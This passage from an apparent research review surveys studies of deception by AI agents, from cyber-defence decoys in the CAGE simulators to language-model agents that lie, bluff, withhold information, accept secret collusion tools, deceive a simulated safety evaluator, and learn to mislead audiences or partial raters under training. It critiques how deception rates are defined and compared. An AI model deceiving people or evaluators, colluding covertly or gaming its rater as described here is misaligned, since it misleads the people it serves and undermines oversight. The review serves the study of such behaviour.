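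They also found that the CAGE 4 simulator discards any order an agent receives while it is busy with an action that takes several steps, without reporting an error. KEEP avoids this by checking whether the agent is free. If a defender has no such check, a count of the decoys it ordered might include some that never existed. Evidence of deception in CAGE 4 should therefore come from the actions that the simulator carried out and from what red then did.

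Unlike the scripts, human attackers can treat real machines differently when they think deception is possible. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Tularosa study, in which professional security testers spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network. Some copies had decoys and others didn't, and the researchers told some participants in each group that there might be deception.

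Decoys slowed the testers' progress against real targets. Testers who faced decoys and had received the warning used a compromised administrator account less than those who had neither. Testers who believed deception was present were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. A defender might therefore benefit from an attacker's suspicion as well as its mistakes, but an agent trained in CAGE 2 couldn't learn this because its opponents are never suspicious.

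Major and colleagues propose using data from such studies to estimate what human attackers value. They would use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Designers could then train defenders against more realistic opponents. Major and colleagues also warn that attackers may learn to expect and avoid a fixed set of tricks, so the defender would have to keep changing its deception.

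### Could a defender invent a new deception?

A CAGE 2 defender can use only the types of decoy on its list, so any new form of deception would have to come from its ordinary actions. For example, it might leave an infected computer alone so that the attacker keeps wasting time there, unaware that it has been noticed. Kiely and colleagues' charts wouldn't reveal such a tactic, because they show only how often agents chose each kind of action. In the CAGE and CyberBattleSim studies, the designers supplied every deceptive move that the researchers identify.

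Language models could make it easier to test whether defenders can invent deceptive tactics. Researchers have begun to use them as attackers in CAGE 4, and Rice and colleagues cite one evaluation that tested them against a published learned defender. A language-model defender that could write its own commands would be less limited than one choosing from 145 listed actions. It might write a fake password file or a misleading login message that nobody had supplied. But a language model's training data would probably cover honeypots and how attackers can spot them, so a tactic missing from the action list wouldn't necessarily be new to the model.

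To test for emergent deception, an experimenter could give a learned defender general tools for editing files and configuring services, reward it only for keeping the network running, and leave decoys out of its instructions. The defender would need to have a way to stop the attack without deception. If it made a fake file anyway, the experimenter could repeat the game with the file labelled as fake. A drop in the defender's score would show that it had benefited from the attacker's false belief.

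## Do language-model agents deceive one another without being told to?

A language-model agent can write any sentence, including a false one that no designer supplied, whereas a CAGE 2 defender chooses from a fixed list of actions. Published rates of deception among language-model agents range from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how strongly each experiment encourages deception and how researchers define it.

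### Games that call for deception

Some experiments leave an agent almost no honest way to succeed. In the *Among Us* study described earlier, Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Speaking was the only action available at meetings, so an impostor had to lie, dodge the question or give itself away.

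The impostors deceived mostly by equivocating. Their deception became more common under social pressure but was not reliably linked to winning. Impostors won most games, and the number of impostors affected the result far more than how much the players talked. Because the role called for deception, these results show that the agents can deceive, but not whether they are inclined to.

In one game from *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) told a model that it was a misaligned AI system undergoing a safety test by another model. It could confess or deceive the evaluator. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B chose to deceive every time, even without an extra instruction to do so. Pham ran 40 rounds with Gemini and fewer with the others because the results hardly varied. Deception was one of the two moves Pham had written into the game, so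 the models did not have to come up with it themselves.

### Incentives without instructions

In Pham's second game, the agent had a reason to mislead but was free to be honest. Maya, a restaurant consultant, advises Alex, a tourist who wants authentic food. Maya knows that one restaurant is authentic and the other commercial, and the commercial one pays her a 20% commission. The game is a version of Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, in which a better-informed sender has different interests from the receiver. Pham counted a recommendation of the commercial restaurant as scheming, so the label didn't require anyone to interpret Maya's motives.

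Claude 3.7 Sonnet made that recommendation in 85% of trials when Alex trusted Maya fully and both could see their past consultations. Some models made it in no more than half of their trials, but when they did, Alex followed it 95–100% of the time. Maya benefits from Alex's false belief, and she could have given honest advice by giving up her commission.

*Do Language Models Deceive?* reports a similar result from simulated art auctions between several leading models, which deceived in 44% of competitive interactions without being instructed to. The models themselves labelled their tactics, for example as "false disinterest", and their private reasoning differed from what they said in public. These labels are useful evidence of what the models were doing. But bidders ordinarily hide their interest, and a model might describe a cautious bid as misdirection because people write about auctions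 that way.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents managed industry, weapons and a shared natural environment. An agent could declare its next attack to its neighbours and then do something else, so its declarations could be checked against its actions. Agents made false declarations even when the prompt gave them no permission to lie. They made more when given permission, and most of the increase was bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals. Agents lied less when they could see how much of the environment remained.

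The researchers had also falsely told the agents that green energy would restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage. An agent that repeated this would be passing on misinformation. The false declarations were different because they concerned the agent's own next move. Even so, an agent might declare an attack honestly and then change its plan, as CICERO's developers argued in its defence. Comparing declarations with actions can't distinguish a change of plan from a bluff.

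### Small changes in wording

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept tools for cheating. They offered players in two games a private channel to one partner, or private advice on how to help that partner. They told players that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and players could refuse it. Small models received each offer 500 times and larger ones 100 times. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

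Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90%. Removing the instruction to maximise points also affected at least some models. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The study measures willingness to gain an advantage that others don't know about. Accepting a secret tool isn't yet deception, because nobody has been misled at that point.

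*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect from a single sentence. Four agents, each a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to a larger group. An agent that chooses the fourth, a "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the prompt says that this knowledge is secret. All four aim to maximise their score, but nobody tells them to deceive.

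Casey and colleagues ran 392 games with eight recent models. Each model was the informed agent in 49 games. Three other models labelled the messages without knowing who had sent them or which room was deadly, and fixed rules turned the labels into a category for each game. The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

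The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. The rate fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Grok and Claude Fable 5. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents now pressed the informed one to identify itself. The number of games in the category for false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied knowing anything.

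The 73% depends on a definition of deception that includes games in which the informed agent stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room. These make up 69% of Grok's games, so Grok's rate would fall from 100% to 31% if they didn't count as deceptive. Most of the remaining deceptive games involved luring, in which the informed agent proposed the death room to another player. Luring misleads the other player but need not involve a false statement.

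It is less clear how much the informed agents gained. They ended up alone with food in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive ones, partly because the others often disbelieved honest warnings. In a separate test with more trusting opponents, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to make it more honest. Its deception rate fell from 86% to zero, and it ended up alone with food in 27% of games instead of 80%. Deception probably helped there, although the opponents' faster responses also contributed to the second drop.

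Prompts that set a moral tone can also change how often agents deceive. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tested seven models under instructions that ranged from "Ethical" to "Ruthless" and counted deception that continued under follow-up questions. The rate rose from 7% to 60% for agents working alone and from 37% to 83% for groups. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), telling traders in a prediction market to think strategically had no robust effect on lying or withholding information. The study's design can't show whether the traders were unwilling to deceive or unable to work out a more complex deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived by default. They did so more often when given permission, but they didn't win more bids.

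### Promises the agents did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in six games. In each game, a prompt gave one model the rules and payoffs, an announcement attributed to that model, and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its action in private. One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive meal passes much of its cost to the others.

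Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in groups of three, four and five players. They covered every distinct combination of announcements, sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer. They counted a lie whenever a model's action differed from its announcement, so scoring required no judge. On average, the models lied in 56.6% of scenarios.

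A second model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 of these lies on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant that the reasoning didn't mention the announcement, and the highest meant that it discussed privacy or the strategy of breaking a promise. For most models, the reasoning behind most broken promises didn't acknowledge that the agent was breaking one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the usual failure looks more like unreflective pursuit of the payoff than deliberate deception.

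That conclusion is reasonable, but "lie" is too strong for what the experiment measured. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and a model that didn't choose to make a promise has less reason to mention it when it acts. The other players existed only as text in the prompt, so no other agent formed a false belief. Some of the broken promises would also have helped the group. In the El Farol Bar game, a night out is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who announces "go" and then stays home makes the bar less crowded.

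The result is better evidence about whether models treat announcements as commitments. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models plan to break their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

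The rate of broken announcements varied greatly between games. According to *When Agents Lie*, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% in a game that rewards coordinated effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that second game. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% in the Diner's Dilemma, yet its agents averaged 2.99 points, almost exactly the score for full cooperation. Since there were only two possible orders, they must usually have announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. Although the two models broke announcements at nearly the same rate, only GPT-5.2's announcements hid an attempt to make others pay.

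### A settlement without a payoff table

The same research group then asked whether agents plan deception mainly because these games require them to plan and announce something. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) gives agents no payoff table and doesn't require them to announce anything. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), gives the full design.

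Four copies of GPT-5.4, running at low reasoning effort, act as scouts for a shared settlement. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water, uses one of each per round, and fails if either runs out. The scouts explore four regions connected in a ring, and each scout sees only its current region. In each of ten rounds, a scout writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, delivers supplies or stays put.

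Each scout also has a one-sentence goal. In the aligned condition, all four must ensure that the settlement survives. In the competitive condition, each must finish with the most resources. The mixed condition has two aligned scouts, one competitive scout and one that must visit every region. Fifty games in each condition gave 6,000 agent-rounds, each being one agent's turn to speak and act.

A program with fixed rules compared each report with a log of what its sender had observed. It flagged fabrication, such as a report on a region the sender had never visited. It also flagged claims that nothing had happened when something had, and vague wording such as "some" for five or more units. It left out reports it couldn't check and didn't test whether agents kept their promises.

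Aligned agents had the highest rate, with 28.65% of checkable messages flagged, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. But competitive agents spoke much less. Shi therefore calculated a per-opportunity rate, which divides the number of deceptive messages by the number of agent-rounds, including those in which the agent sent nothing.

| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
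|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |

Competitive agents look slightly more deceptive than mixed groups per message, but much less deceptive per opportunity. A receiver deciding whether to trust a message needs the per-message rate, while someone estimating how many false messages a group will produce needs the per-opportunity rate.

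Fabrication also increased during the games, from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links this to dwindling supplies, but threats became more common too and the end of the game drew nearer, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. Private messages were deceptive more often than public ones in every condition. Among competitive agents, the rates were 43.7% for private messages and 16.3% for public ones, although that group sent only 87 private messages.

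### Strategic silence

A competitive scout that finds gold can write in its plan that it won't share the discovery, then send no message. The program records no deception because there is no message to flag. Shi calls this strategic silence. To detect it, a second copy of GPT-5.4 read each private plan alongside the labels for that round's messages. It classified a round as premeditated if the plan described the kind of deception that followed, or if the plan described withholding and the agent then sent no message. It classified a round as impulsive if the agent sent a deceptive message without a matching plan.

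Among competitive agents, 24.65% of rounds were premeditated, compared with 10.15% for mixed groups and 4.75% for aligned agents. Most of these premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message (92.9% for competitive agents, 85.2% for mixed groups and 61.1% for aligned agents). Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives the share of all its rounds that involved planned withholding rather than planned deceptive messages.

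| Share of agent-rounds | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned withholding, no deceptive message | 2.9% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Planned deceptive message | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Unplanned deceptive message | 20.1% | 12.2% | 6.2% |

Planned deceptive messages were about equally rare in all three conditions. Competition increased withholding and reduced unplanned falsehoods, mostly because competitive agents said less.

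This weakens the claim that language-model agents usually plan their deception. The 90% figure from *When Agents Lie* is a share of broken announcements, whereas 24.65% is a share of all agent-rounds. A closer comparison is the share of rounds with a deceptive message in which the agent had planned it. From the table, this is about 8% for aligned agents, 11% for mixed groups and 22% for competitive ones. These figures are somewhat low because a plan counts only if it matches the type of deception, so an agent that planned to hide its supplies but invented a report counts as impulsive. Even so, the gap is large, and it suggests that compulsory announcements turn planned withholding into planned false statements.

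The study also challenges the view that the deception is an artefact of the prompts, since aligned agents had no deceptive role and no instruction to mislead. But the prompts were less neutral than the published summary suggests. Shi and colleagues write that no prompt referred to deception or strategy, yet the template printed in the thesis tells agents to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and then asks for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share".

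An agent filling in that form is likely to name something it won't share. If it then sends nothing, the judge can count the round as premeditated. So the form could explain some of the strategic silence, but not the difference between conditions, because every agent received it. Running the same games without that line would show how much silence remains.

The false reports are harder to attribute to the form, because it doesn't require agents to make anything up. It is unclear whether these reports count as deception. An aligned scout gains nothing by sending others to look for water that isn't there, and its plan usually showed no intent to mislead. Shi describes the reports as reactive confabulation, meaning that the model fills a gap with something plausible. If so, most would be misinformation under the functional definition. The aligned agents had some reason to compete, since the instructions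 said that survivors would be ranked by personal gold, but a false report about water would rarely improve an agent's rank.

The experiment therefore provides mixed evidence for the artefact view. Agents still sent false messages after the deceptive role was removed, but many of those messages may not count as deception. All the results come from one model at one setting.

Silence is also hard to interpret. It deceives only if others take it to mean that there is nothing to report, and competitive scouts sent so few messages that their silence would rarely have suggested that. Agents may also simply fail to mention something. In the war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), players who built a missile silo acknowledged anything nuclear in only 14% of the accompanying messages. *Age of LLM* treats this result cautiously because a model might have forgotten to write the optional message. The private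 plans in Shi's study are better evidence of intent to withhold information, but they don't show that anyone was misled.

### One message under two labelling rules

An example from Shi shows how much the rules matter. Agent 1 visits the Mines, sees five units of gold and tells Agent 0, which has never been there. Agent 0 then reports to the others, "Mines has 5 gold."

The message is a fabrication under the rule Shi used, because Agent 0 never observed the region it describes, but it is true under a rule that compares messages with the actual state of the game. Suppose an agent sends ten checkable messages, made up of seven accurate first-hand reports, two messages that are false under either rule, and this one. Its deception rate is 30% under the rule Shi used and 20% under the other.

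The same change could alter the study's ranking. If a third of the aligned agents' flagged messages were accurate second-hand reports, the second rule would cut their rate from 28.65% to 19.1%, level with the mixed groups if the mixed groups' rate didn't fall too. Aligned agents sent the most messages and had the most reason to pass on news, so they may have been especially likely to be flagged under the first rule for being helpful.

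Shi chose the first rule partly because the second would count a guess as truthful if it happened to be right. Neither rule accounts for what Agent 0 had reason to believe. If Agent 1 had made up the claim about the gold, both rules would flag Agent 0's message, although Agent 0 was repeating the claim in good faith. A rule for detecting lies would have to compare the message with everything the sender had seen and been told.

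*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) assesses intent separately from the message. Without seeing the email an agent sends, a model classifies the agent's strategic intent from the reasoning written just before it. Applied to Agent 0, this method would test for a plan to mislead, regardless of whether the gold existed. It would miss the unplanned fabrications that made up most of the aligned agents' deceptive messages.

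### Which rates can be compared

| Study | Rate | Share of what | What counted | Who or what applied the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Language Models Deceive?* | 44% | Competitive interactions | Tactics such as false disinterest | The bidding models |
| Casey and colleagues | 73% | Games | Luring, false statements, bluffing or withholding | Three other models and fixed rules |
| Shi and colleagues, promises | 56.6% | Scenarios | An action that differs from an assigned announcement | Direct comparison |
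| Shi and colleagues, settlement | 28.65% (aligned) | Checkable messages | A report that conflicts with the sender's own observations | Fixed rules |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models or the settings. The promise study counts only broken announcements and the settlement study checks only reports, so 56.6% and 28.65% measure different behaviours. Comparing either with the 73% from *Four Bridges* is also a problem, because that study counts withholding information as deception, and a rate per message can't include it.

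Even with the same definition of deception, the measured rate depends on whether researchers count messages or games. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of being deceptive, independently of the others, and a game contains 20 messages. The chance that a game contains at least one deceptive message is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers could therefore report a deception rate of 5% of messages or 64% of games for the same agents.

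The games and labels changed along with the models, so higher deception rates in later studies don't show that newer models deceive more. *Four Bridges* allows a limited comparison because every model played the same role against the same mix of opponents. Within the Claude and GPT families it tested, more capable models were not less deceptive. It also supports a firm conclusion about the effect of its own prompts, because the researchers kept the game and labels fixed when they told everyone that one player knew the death room.

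Researchers could separate the effect of labels from the effect of behaviour by applying several labelling rules to the same logs. Casey and colleagues plan to release their logs, including the agents' private thoughts. Researchers could then compare each model's deception rate when silence counts as deception, when it doesn't, and when only false statements count, without running another game.

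## Does competition make language-model agents more deceptive?

The deception rates in the previous section mostly describe agents that did not change between games. Agents that learn from winning and losing might deceive more, because winning reinforces any false claims that helped them win. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that language models made more false or misleading claims after adapting to an audience that couldn't check those claims. Few of these experiments show that competition caused the increase, since rewarding a model for pleasing the audience may be enough to produce it.

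### Notes in the prompt and changes to the weights

A language-model agent can adapt in two ways. It can write notes about what worked and read them before the next contest, which leaves its weights unchanged, so deleting the notes restores the original agent. Or developers can train its weights on outputs that won, so that it behaves differently even under its original prompt.

If an agent deceives more after reading its own notes, the underlying model could already deceive, and the notes gave it a reason or a technique. This matters for any agent that keeps a memory. If the agent deceives more after weight training under an unchanged prompt, the training has made false claims more likely, much as selection did in the evolved robots. But the model may not have learned anything new, because training can make an existing behavior more frequent.

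### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* tests adaptation through notes. In each of 50 invented contracts, two agents bid for work from a client. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants, and the researchers chose the profiles to tempt the agents to deceive.

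GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner based only on the bidders' statements. It is instructed to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements, but it can't verify the promises and doesn't remember bidders from earlier contracts. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's private profile and counts the false claims. Human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with 96% of the client's choices, and their labels closely matched the auditor's.

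The researchers calculate three measures from the auditor's counts:

- deception rate, the share of sessions with at least one false claim;
- deception intensity, the average number of distinct false claims per session;
- deception density, the share of an agent's turns that contain a false claim.

Suppose an agent has two sessions of five turns each. It says nothing false in the first and makes three false claims over two turns in the second. Its deception rate is 50%, its intensity is 1.5 and its density is 20% (2 of 10 turns).

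Each agent revised its strategy by reviewing a five-round session, including its opponent's statements. It learned whether it had won and what the client thought, explained the result, and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers allowed only one revision, so there were only two "generations". In the main experiment, the request to revise didn't mention honesty or deception. The bidding prompt either permitted misrepresentation or just told the agent to emphasise its strengths.

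| Model | Win rate, deception allowed | Density, deception allowed | Win rate, deception not mentioned | Density, deception not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.12 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.08 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
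| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.70 |

Density rose for every model in both conditions. The deception rate had little room to rise, since 84–98% of sessions already contained a false claim. Intensity mostly increased, for example from 3.46 to 3.92 for GPT-5 when the prompt didn't mention deception, but it fell slightly for Qwen when deception was allowed. In a follow-up that allowed deception, Gemini's written reflections contained an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%, so many of the false claims were probably deliberate.

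The size of the improvement is doubtful because the "before" figures are the paper's win rates for contests in which each bidder makes a single proposal, and those rates seem too low. The client must choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the paper's longer debates. But in the single-proposal contests, no model won more than 12% of contracts as the first bidder or 8% as the second. An agent in an even contest would win about half, which is close to what the best agents achieved after revision.

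The density figures have a similar problem. Under the paper's formulas, density and deception rate should be equal in one-turn sessions, but Qwen's are 0.70 and 0.94. The rise in density may partly reflect a change in how the researchers measured it. A better test would use sessions of the same length before and after revision. It would also include agents that revised their strategies after random results, to show whether winning and losing made any difference.

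The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a game theory term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population uses it. One revision by one bidder can't show that deception meets this definition.

### How the honest strategies fared

In a smaller test with three models and ten contracts, the researchers told some agents to revise their strategies honestly and gave others deceptive guidance to win at all costs. Kimi won 90% of its contracts with the deceptive guidance. Gemini won all of its contracts even with the honest guidance.

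The researchers then took strategies developed on one contract and tried them on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every new contract with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won only 67% with its honest strategy. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better, which is plausible because an agent can promise whatever the client wants in any contract, whereas an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can offer.

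However, the "honest" agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. *Evolving Deception* interprets the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but the paper defines that number as a count of deceptive claims. Gemini's perfect record is therefore not evidence that honesty can win, and Qwen's weaker transfer is poor evidence against that claim.

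The honest guidance also warned that being caught lying would ruin the agent's reputation, although the client had no way to detect lies. To test how well honest strategies perform, researchers would need contracts that an honest bidder could fulfil and a client that sometimes checked for lies.

### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested changes to models' weights. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

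The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method gave a reward for deceiving, so any deception that resulted counts as "permitted".

Selection of this kind can make false claims more common even if they help only a little. Suppose a fraction p of pitches contains a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one with probability w. The share of winning pitches with a false claim is

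p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

If p is 2% and w is 60%, the share is about 2.4%. If a model learned to match the winners exactly and repeated the process ten times, the share would reach about 11%. El and Zou trained on one set of winners, so the absolute changes should be small.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misleading. Where there are two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

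| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
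| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. El and Zou emphasise relative changes. For example, they report Qwen's rise in disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% as a 188.6% increase. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

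GPT-4o used different criteria for different tasks. For speeches and posts, it looked for numbers that weren't in the source. This caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true number taken from another source and miss a false claim without numbers. For sales, it looked for conduct that American law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. El and Zou cite a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

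When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by biography, training still improved win rates. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average. The reported variation covers only repeated runs of the GPT-4o check, so repeating the training might give different results.

It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices, but GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 2.6% of its pitches in the main test. Even if every flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would explain less than half of the model's 5.9-point advantage in the simulation. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the gain came from other changes, such as more appealing wording.

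### Telling agents to stay truthful

In every prompt, before and after training, El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Misleading claims still increased, but the experiment can't show how much the instruction helped because no prompt omitted it.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions on language-model merchants that wrote product listings. When told to win at all costs, merchants fabricated 82–99% of the product features they added without an honesty instruction and 43–93% with one, depending on the model and the wording. Only a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication by a large amount, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

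### Rivalry or reward?

The model in El and Zou's experiment never faced a rival during training, because it wrote both versions itself. It adapted to an audience, which a single agent can also do. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) provides further evidence that deception doesn't require competition. Its agents, which had no competitors, performed tasks such as online shopping for a rater that saw only part of their work. Reinforcement learning for task success drove their deception rate to nearly 100%. This fits the incentive view, since the agents could gain from actions the rater was unlikely to see.

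In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained agents in a bargaining game between a buyer and a seller, who exchanged offers and messages. Each had a private price limit and earned the difference between that limit and the final price. Before training, agents that knew both limits scored only 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Misleading their opponents didn't help them, since the less informed side usually got more than half of the available gains.

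Reinforcement learning that rewarded only profit then made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. Training both sides together favoured the seller and reduced the total gains from trade. These results are more direct evidence about the effect of opponents than El and Zou's, but the reward alone might explain the change here too.

Testing the effect of competition requires varying only the competition. Yang and colleagues come closest, with a setting that controls how many products are sold by more than one merchant. They report that fabrication was negligible when a merchant's products were distinctive and rose sharply when rivals sold the same ones. The merchants had received no extra training, so the result is evidence that competition affects what agents do, but not that it affects what they learn.

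### When honesty pays

Yang and colleagues also tested whether merchants would lie less if a bad reputation cost them sales. Their platform can't check listings, but it sees complaints, some of which come from satisfied customers by mistake. After each round, a merchant's reputation falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the level the platform forgives, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The factor with λ raises the penalty for trusted sellers, whose buyers are less likely to notice or report a lie. With τ at 0.075, a merchant with 5% mistaken complaints loses nothing. With λ at 3.6, each excess complaint costs a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation left.

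The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants that lied, but it barely changed how often merchants fabricated features. They fabricated less only when a note after each fall in reputation reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had done. With the note kept in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models and by 17 and 34 in two closed ones, compared with merchants that received a generic note and no penalty. Without memory, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

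Yang and colleagues describe this as honesty from self-interest rather than obedience, since the note never mentions honesty. But they also report that showing it every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the wording itself had an effect. To separate that effect from self-interest, they would need to give unpenalised merchants the same note at the same moments. Their generic note isn't an adequate control because it left out reputation.

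*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested verification in a market where GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 for selling a high-quality item honestly and $6 for selling a low-quality item as high quality. When ratings were the only restraint, all the sellers planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter.

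In a second market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and proved it false. If buyers challenge a fraction q of false claims, a false claim with a deposit earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest claim earns once q exceeds 1/4. Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Deposits were optional, so the system also depended on buyers being wary of sellers who didn't offer one.

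Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times. In further tests, sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial pressure. Deposits nearly eliminated counterfeits when the messages were about platform fees or debt. When the messages described a price war, deposits made little difference, and there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with them and 9.8 without. The price war existed only in the messages, because the platform set the prices. Even without deposits, counterfeit sales stayed below 10 in these tests, far fewer than the original 45.8, so talking to other sellers may have reduced cheating too.

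In both market studies, agents adapted through their prompts and memories, so deleting those memories might also remove their honesty. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* changed the agents' weights instead. Altering how the rater judged agents during training reduced deception to nearly 0% in all three tasks, and the agents still learned to complete them.

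## How deception arises in groups that nobody designed to deceive

The bidders and merchants described so far could each gain from their own false claims. When agents share work, false information can also reach people through agents that had no reason to doubt it. Agents may relay unverified claims as if someone had checked them, copy a trick that worked for others, defer to a majority or an assigned role, or mislead people to protect another agent. Experiments published in 2026 provide some evidence for all four. In the clearest cases of deception, though, at least one agent had information that contradicted what it told others.

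### Unverified claims relayed as checked

Suppose a report passes through five hand-offs, and each has a 3% chance of adding an unsupported claim. If the hand-offs are independent, the share of final reports with at least one such claim is

1 − 0.97⁵,

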